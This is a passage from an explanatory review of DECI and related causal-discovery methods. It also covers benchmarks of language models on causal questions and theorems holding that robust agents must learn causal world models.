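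Geffner and colleagues cite both criticisms in an appendix, as limitations of earlier methods that DECI's extensions might help with, but they do not test this. They also do not report standardising the random-graph data, which would remove the clue, so DECI's high discovery scores on those graphs may be partly an artefact. DECI's lead over NOTEARS is harder to explain this way, since NOTEARS should benefit from the clue at least as much.

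Three of the two-variable CSuite problems offer better evidence, because both variables have a variance of 1. In one, no method could find the causal direction. In the other two, spline DECI found it, with errors of 0.022 and 0.043, compared with about 0.5 and 1.5 for the PC pairings. So DECI can find causal direction without relying on a difference in variance, at least between two variables.

### Assumptions that nobody can check

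A more basic objection is that real relationships may not follow an additive noise model, a problem that standardising the data would not fix. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is impossible to check in most real settings. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2022) say in their survey of the field, *Deep Causal Learning*, that most discovery methods need strong assumptions that are often impossible to verify.

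The DECI team responds by combining discovery with what people already know. They tested this on two simulated datasets with nine variables, using a prior that favoured a blurred version of the true graph. In the linear Gaussian dataset, where the data cannot identify the graph, DECI alone got the graph wrong, and adding the prior improved its estimates of effects. In the other dataset, which was identifiable but difficult, even a weak prior (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1) was enough for perfect estimates. The prior was correct in both tests, though, and one from a confident but mistaken expert would presumably make the estimates worse.

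### Hidden causes

When Geffner and colleagues hid a confounder in a small simulated problem, DECI's error rose from about 0.018 to about 0.035. They report that hidden confounding was the only violation of DECI's assumptions, among those they tested, that severely degraded performance.

DDECI is the team's extension for such cases. Ashman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning in the Presence of Latent Confounders via Neural ADMG Learning*, add a second kind of link to the graph, a two-headed arrow between variables that share an unrecorded cause. Each two-headed arrow gets an invented variable of its own, and a neural network guesses that variable's value for every row. The equation for a recorded variable becomes

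$$x_i = f_i(\text{recorded parents}) + g_i(\text{hidden parents}) + z_i$$

Training then estimates both kinds of arrow together, in much the same way as DECI.

In a simulated problem with five variables and two hidden confounders, DDECI's error was 0.022, against 0.046 for DECI. This gain is uncertain because the standard error of DECI's result was 0.025. The rival method CAM-UV did slightly better than DDECI, with an error of 0.017. DDECI was better than CAM-UV at finding the hidden confounders but worse at finding the causal links between observed variables. Ashman and colleagues also report that DDECI had lower errors than the rival methods on a version of IHDP when the methods used the same noise model.

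DDECI replaces the assumption of no hidden causes with narrower ones. The effects of hidden and recorded causes must add together, without altering each other. More seriously, a hidden cause may link two variables only if there is no direct arrow between them. In the partner example, ambition affects both joining and growth, and joining also affects growth directly. DDECI rules out this combination, which would worry the company most. When Ashman and colleagues dropped the restriction in the five-variable problem, the error rose to 0.239, because the model added a direct arrow between two variables that only shared a hidden cause. They leave the case where two variables have both a hidden cause and a direct arrow to future work.

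### Records over time

Dated records make causal direction easier to determine, since a cause cannot come after its effect. *Rhino* (Gong, Jennings and colleagues, 2022) adapts DECI to time series by learning a separate grid of arrows for each delay, plus one for effects that appear within the same time step. Only that last grid can contain loops, so only it needs the loop penalty. Rhino also lets past values change the spread of the noise. In an example from the paper, students who recently did well in algebra tests should do well in the next exam, with little variation.

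On Netsim, a set of simulated brain scans covering 15 regions, Rhino scored 0.99 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best rival scored 0.93. On DREAM3, five simulated networks of 100 genes, Rhino scored between 0.57 and 0.69. It generally beat its rivals there, but by small margins, and no method did well. Gong and colleagues call both benchmarks "real-world", although they consist of simulated measurements.

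The team's other simulations suggest that much of Rhino's accuracy comes from knowing the order of events. With 5 variables, Rhino scored 0.59 out of 1 for delayed arrows and 0.20 for arrows within a time step, although some datasets had no same-step arrows to find, which may pull the second average down. Within a time step, Rhino has the same difficulty with direction as DECI, and its guarantee needs similar conditions on the functions. Rhino also assumes no latent confounders and a stationary process, meaning one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. A sales history that spans a recession or a change of strategy could easily violate the stationarity assumption.

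### When the direction is uncertain

The CSuite results support the suspicion that DECI represents uncertainty about the direction of arrows poorly because it samples them independently. In the linear Gaussian problem, a method should give each direction a probability of one half. Averaging the two effects then produces an error of about 0.5, which is almost exactly what PC had in every run. Spline DECI had a lower median error, 0.149, but its error varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.454 over 20 runs.

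Geffner and colleagues say that DECI learns a uniform posterior here, but if each run had done so, the errors would have clustered around 0.5, as PC's did. The wide spread suggests that individual runs settled on one direction and were right about half the time. Ranking by median error favors this behavior, because the median is low if slightly more than half of the runs pick the right direction. For a user with one dataset and one trained model, a confident guess is worse than a posterior that shows the direction is uncertain.

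Annadani, Pawlowski and colleagues (2023) addressed the problem in *BayesDAG*, which Zhang and Gong co-wrote. Their method gives each variable a position in a causal order and allows arrows only from earlier variables to later ones, which rules out loops without a penalty. It samples whole graphs and their functions from the posterior, so in principle an arrow could point one way in 60 percent of the samples and the other way in 40 percent. The method still assumes additive noise and no latent confounders, and a sampler can miss plausible graphs if it doesn't run long enough.

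### Use outside the tests

None of the 27 datasets uses the measured result of a real intervention as the correct answer. Evidence from practice could fill that gap, but little of it is relevant to DECI.

The education company Eedi has used the project's work for quizzes and for recommending lessons. The quizzes don't test DECI because they are a "best next question" problem. Recommending lessons is a "best next action" problem and would be a better test, but the papers on DECI, DDECI and Rhino report no trial comparing students who received such recommendations with students who did not. The Rhino paper uses algebra students only as an illustration.

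The reported tripling of marketing efficiency in a Microsoft partner programme has the same weakness. Neither version of Geffner and colleagues' paper analyses partner records or describes a comparison group. Without one, the tripling could mislead in the same way as the raw 5.8-point gap in the partner example, because Microsoft may have directed its marketing towards firms that were going to grow anyway.

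## Does reliable decision-making AI need causal reasoning?

DECI's mixed record doesn't settle the broader claim behind it, that AI systems need causal reasoning to make reliable decisions. The team argued for this claim in two papers. *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Bauer and colleagues, 2023) examined how the language models of the time handled causal questions. *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* (Gupta, Gong and colleagues, 2024) focused on robots and other agents that act in the physical world.

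Together, the papers argue roughly that to choose an action well, a system has to predict what the action will cause, and that a model trained only on observations cannot reliably make such predictions. They also argue that when the stakes are high, people need to see the assumptions and steps behind an answer before they trust it. Gupta and colleagues cite a proof that any agent able to cope with changed conditions must have learned a causal model.

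### Good decisions from bad estimates

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a sales manager with 1,000 dealers who can give only 100 of them a membership and wants the highest revenue growth. They write that answering requires knowing the programme's effect on every customer. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that decisions of this kind need less. If τ(x) is the average effect on dealers with characteristics x, and c is the cost of enrolling one, the best decision is

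$$a^*(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (enrol)} & \text{if } \tau(x) > c \\ 0 \text{ (do not enrol)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An error in τ(x) does harm only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of c. Suppose membership costs the equivalent of 2 points of growth and would add 3 points for a certain dealer. An estimate of 9 would still lead the manager to enrol the dealer, while an estimate of 1.5, though much closer to the truth, would lead the manager to wrongly leave the dealer out.

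For the same reason, confounded records can lead to better decisions than a clean experiment. Suppose a small randomised trial gives estimates for this dealer that centre on the true value of 3, with a standard deviation of 2. About 31 percent of them would fall below 2 and mislead the manager. Estimates from a large set of sales records might centre on 2.5 because of confounding, but with a standard deviation of only 0.5, so only about 16 percent would fall below 2. If stronger confounding moved the centre to 1.5, about 84 percent would fall below 2, and collecting more records would raise that share. The manager can't tell from the records alone how strong the confounding is.

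Fernández-Loría and Provost tested a more extreme version on data from Criteo, an advertising company that had shown an ad to a random 85 percent of about 14 million users. They trained one decision tree to predict the ad's effect on each user, and another to predict only who would buy without seeing the ad. The second tree had less than a sixth as much data to learn from, and none of it showed how people respond to ads. Yet it was better at finding the users the ad affected most. Those users were also the most likely buyers, and purchases are much easier to predict than effects.

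This shortcut depends on outcomes and effects being correlated. Fernández-Loría and Provost note that it has done badly in customer retention, where an offer can drive some customers away. It would also fail in the version of the partner programme that adds 3 points of growth to small firms and nothing to large ones, because a company that enrolled the firms with the highest predicted growth would choose the large ones.

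So a system can make good decisions without accurate effect estimates, but checking whether they are good still requires causal evidence. Fernández-Loría and Provost could compare their two trees only because Criteo had randomised the ads, and they recommend experiments for evaluating any targeting rule. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) adds that most methods for learning decisions rely on causal assumptions, such as the absence of unmeasured confounders, even when nobody states them.

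### What language models can do with causal questions

Zhang and colleagues sorted causal questions into three types and tried examples of each on GPT-4, through Microsoft's Bing, in March 2023.

| Type of question | Example | GPT-4's performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying causes from existing knowledge | Will a minor spine injury make my shoulder numb? | Good, though not fully reliable |
| 2. Discovering new knowledge from data | Given these climate measurements, does A cause B or B cause A? | No answer, but it recognised a causal discovery problem |
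| 3. Estimating the consequences of actions | Which 100 of my 1,000 dealers should get a membership? | Wrong or unstable answers |

GPT-4 also chose software poorly. The researchers told it that the relationships in one dataset were linear, but it recommended two nonlinear methods, one meant for time series. When they supplied an estimated effect for each dealer, it picked the highest estimates in one trial and gave a confused answer in another. The test was informal, with one printed answer per question, although Zhang and colleagues say repeated trials gave answers of similar quality.

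They expected language models to master questions about existing knowledge. For the other two types of question, they proposed "causal modules", causal software that a language model could call the way it calls Python to multiply large numbers. The alternative was a new kind of training that would build causal understanding into the model itself.

The weaknesses they described soon began to shrink. In *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, González and Nori (2024) asked models whether numbers were divisible by 6, then asked again under a counterfactual assumption about divisibility by 3. GPT-3.5 was nearly perfect on the direct questions but wrong more than a quarter of the time on the counterfactual ones. GPT-4 had a low error rate on both.

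By 2026, models were close to people at finding causes in a text. On *METER* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro identified causal relations with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 95.8 percent for people. Counterfactual questions were harder. Qwen3-Next-Thinking, a model trained for reasoning, scored 72.5 percent on them, while people scored 91.0 percent. In *CCRV-Bench* (2026), models also identified the causal structure in a picture more reliably than they predicted an altered outcome. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked open-ended questions about long chains of consequences, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100. Models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the mechanisms are more stable.

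These tests all use text or pictures. In *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) point out that few benchmarks include questions about what an action would do, and that most use news and Wikipedia rather than material such as medical records. Two other studies are closer to the sales manager's question, which is about numbers.

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions with real datasets, taken from published political science papers and from textbooks. The model wrote and ran its own analysis. It chose the right general strategy for 81 percent of the questions but got every detail of the design right for only 38 percent. Even so, the median error of its estimates was 13.5 percent, and it confidently reported an effect in the wrong direction in only about 1 percent of cases.

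In 28 of the design errors, GPT-5.3 chose the right strategy but gave the wrong technical name to the effect it was estimating. Others were errors of causal reasoning. In 24 cases, all using the infant health data on which Geffner and colleagues tested DECI, the model treated the records as a randomised trial and adjusted for nothing, although the treated and untreated groups were not comparable. Even so, the median error for questions of this type was only 4 percent. The model did worst on instrumental variable designs, where the median error was 50 percent. These designs rely on something that affects the treatment and can affect the outcome only through it.

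A fixed procedure can help a model avoid such mistakes. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 increasing support, from a bare prompt to a complete causal workflow. With the complete workflow, the model recovered the true effect in nine of ten datasets. Causal-Copilot, described in the survey *Causal MAS* (2025), has a language model choose from a library of causal methods. Both the workflow and Causal-Copilot are close to the causal modules that Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

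Models do worse when they aren't told what to estimate. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave models a simulated production system whose output had fallen, with about 25 controls and a budget of 15 experiments. To pass, a model had to find a fix that recovered at least 90 percent of the possible improvement and explain the cause correctly. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43 percent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent. On a separate set of questions that named the effect to estimate, nine of 17 models scored 96 percent or more with at least one agent design.

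Counting only the fixes, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about 53 percent of cases. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them succeeded in 51 percent, and the best script that ran causal discovery before testing succeeded in 46 percent. Correlation was good enough for choosing what to test, and the experiments then separated causes from coincidences. The benchmark may understate what models could do in a real plant, because Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles at random so that background knowledge wouldn't help. Memory also limited GPT-6 Astra, whose pass rate rose from 41 percent in its first run to 56 percent when it could see its full history instead of only its own notes.

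Gupta and colleagues had already conceded that a predictive model can be causal if it learns from interventions. If the company in the partner example had enrolled firms at random, a model that predicted growth from size and membership would estimate the programme's effect on firms of each size. The team's objection to ordinary prediction is therefore about the data used, and it applies much less to an agent that can run experiments than to a system that only has records.

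### Can stated assumptions earn trust?

Trust was another reason Zhang and colleagues wanted causal methods. They complained that GPT-4 skipped steps or made mistakes in them "with seeming confidence", which could be dangerous in a high-stakes decision. They argued that a model would be more trustworthy if it stated its assumptions and showed how its conclusion followed from them.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind causal guarantees are "often not verifiable", and DECI depends on several that may be impossible to check. People can still challenge an assumption if it is stated explicitly. For example, an employee can check the claim "Joining the programme cannot change a firm's recorded size" against the date of the record. "No unrecorded trait affects both joining and growth" is harder to check, but a manager who knows the partner firms might be able to say that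 it is false.

In Sawarni and colleagues' benchmark, for example, GPT-5.3 had to list its control variables, and it listed none for a question about parliamentary gender quotas and health spending. A reader can therefore see that the model did not adjust for differences between countries, which the estimate alone would not have shown.

But an explanation is an imperfect guide to whether a decision is good. In Chen and colleagues' test, only 55 percent of the working fixes came with a correct account of the cause, so someone who accepted only correctly explained fixes would have rejected nearly half of those that worked. When a fix is easy and safe to try, the result is better evidence than the explanation. Stated assumptions matter more where trials are slow, expensive or harmful, as with a drug dose, but an untestable assumption is also most dangerous in those cases.

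### What an adaptable agent must have learned

The theorem that Gupta and colleagues rely on comes from two researchers at Google DeepMind. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that if an agent makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct the environment's causal graph and probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The result has demanding conditions:

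- The agent must do nearly as well as possible after every "local" intervention on the environment, and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told also satisfies the theorem.
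- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. An agent that can always do the same thing has no need to learn anything.
- The decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose it chooses between options A and B. Under one intervention, the known payoffs make A worse than B by 1. Under a second, A's advantage is an unknown amount Δ. The observer offers the agent a lottery in which the second intervention happens with probability p and the first happens otherwise. The agent should switch to A when

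$$p\,\Delta - (1-p) = 0$$

If it switches at p = 0.25, Δ must be 3. The observer repeats this with many interventions to learn how the variables affect one another, including variables the agent never sees. The reconstruction is exact for an optimal agent, but if the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem excludes a few finely balanced environments in which a variable can change without affecting the expected payoff.

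The theorem required that the decision not affect the environment, which was a problem for the team's argument. Sorting patients by risk meets this condition because a label doesn't change an illness, but enrolling a firm to make it grow violates it, as does a robot moving a cup. The theorem therefore didn't yet cover robots when Gupta and colleagues cited it in support of causal models for them. Richens and Everitt expected that the condition could be dropped, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version for agents whose actions change their surroundings.

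Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reached a related result without requiring the environment to change. Their agent pursues goals made up of several steps, in an environment that it can observe completely. Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another, n the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle, and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. An observer can then recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

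$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.25 when n is 10 and 0.07 when n is 100. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate models. But Richens and colleagues proved that nothing can be recovered from an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent only has to identify the best action, and its choices don't show how much better that action is than the others. This fits Fernández-Loría and Provost's point about one-off decisions such as choosing dealers.

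Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) weakened the requirements further, requiring an agent only to perform well on average across a set of test goals and allowing it to act partly at random. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the agent's choices still reveal the approximate effects of its actions. They do not in general reveal counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. They also do not always reveal how variables within the same time step affect one another, which is also where DECI's time-series version, Rhino, had the most difficulty.

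These theorems concern the information an agent has, and none requires it to contain a causal graph. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which means that either can be worked out from the other. A neural network designed without causes in mind could satisfy the theorem, with its causal knowledge spread across millions of weights. The theorems therefore support the claim that robust agents need causal knowledge, but they don't show that engineers have to build in graphs or use methods like DECI.

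Richens and Everitt point out that training a system to cope with changed conditions involves a hidden causal discovery problem, which limits what an agent can learn from records. Two causal graphs fit the table of partner firms equally well, and the right response to some changes depends on which graph is true. No training method could therefore produce an agent that handles all such changes from that table alone.

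### From guarantees to tests

To give the agent more than records to learn from, Gupta and colleagues proposed a "foundation veridical world model", a single large model that would predict the consequences of actions across many environments and kinds of robot. It would learn from passive data such as internet video, from demonstrations, and from the agent's own interactions. In their example, a robot handles a cup and a drawer. The model should predict that the cup will break if the robot skips the step of opening the drawer, and it should ignore the cup's colour.

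This was a change of direction for a team whose main method had a theoretical guarantee. Gupta and colleagues gave three reasons for relying less on guarantees. Cameras and touch sensors don't produce well-defined variables for a graph to connect. The conditions for a guarantee may not hold. And researchers have to work out case by case whether the data can determine an effect, which suits a single dataset better than a general-purpose model. Gupta and colleagues proposed judging models mainly by how well they predict what happens when an agent acts, first in simulators and eventually in the real world. They expected older measures, such as the accuracy of a recovered graph, to become less relevant.

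The change makes sense for robots, which can try an action and see what happens. It would also fill the main gap in the evidence for DECI, which nobody has checked against the measured result of a real intervention. But testing covers only the actions someone tries, and a veridical model is supposed to predict the results of other actions correctly too. Trusting those predictions would again require an assumption, this time that the untried actions resemble the tested ones.

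The team had already tried to build a general causal model, for tables rather than robots. *Towards Causal Foundation Model* (2023), by Jiaqi Zhang, Cheng Zhang and colleagues, linked effect estimation to attention, the operation a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) uses to take weighted averages of its inputs. Some methods of estimating effects also use weighted averages. For example, half of all the partner firms are large, but those that stayed out of the programme comprise 20 large firms and 80 small ones. Giving each large firm four times the weight of a small one makes this group match the whole population. Its average growth then becomes 6, the correct figure for keeping every firm out if size influences joining. A network that learned to produce such weights from many tables could then produce them for a new one. This approach still needs outside knowledge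 of the graph, however, because balancing the groups by size doesn't show whether size influences joining or the reverse. Gupta and colleagues describe such work as in its early stages and confined to tabular data with predefined tasks.

Other researchers have since added causal structure to world models. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) reports that models with causal structure generalised better and made more consistent counterfactual predictions than the same kinds of model without it. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) describes an agent that experiments to find out how causal relationships change between situations, and reports that it generalised to new settings in a robot-arm task. These results suggest that explicit causal structure can be useful, but they don't show that agents need it. A general model of the kind the team proposed is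 still a goal, and *Toward Causal Foundation World Models* (Yang, 2026) presents it as a research agenda.

The safety benefit is also only a proposal. Many robots that work near people rely on simple limits, such as a maximum force. Gupta and colleagues argue that these may not be enough in places like nursing homes, where robots must touch people to do their job, and that a model of physical consequences could support "more nuanced safety constraints". They report no experiment with a robot. A test would compare a robot that uses such a model with one that uses a force limit on the same tasks, counting both the tasks completed and the times someone could have been hurt.
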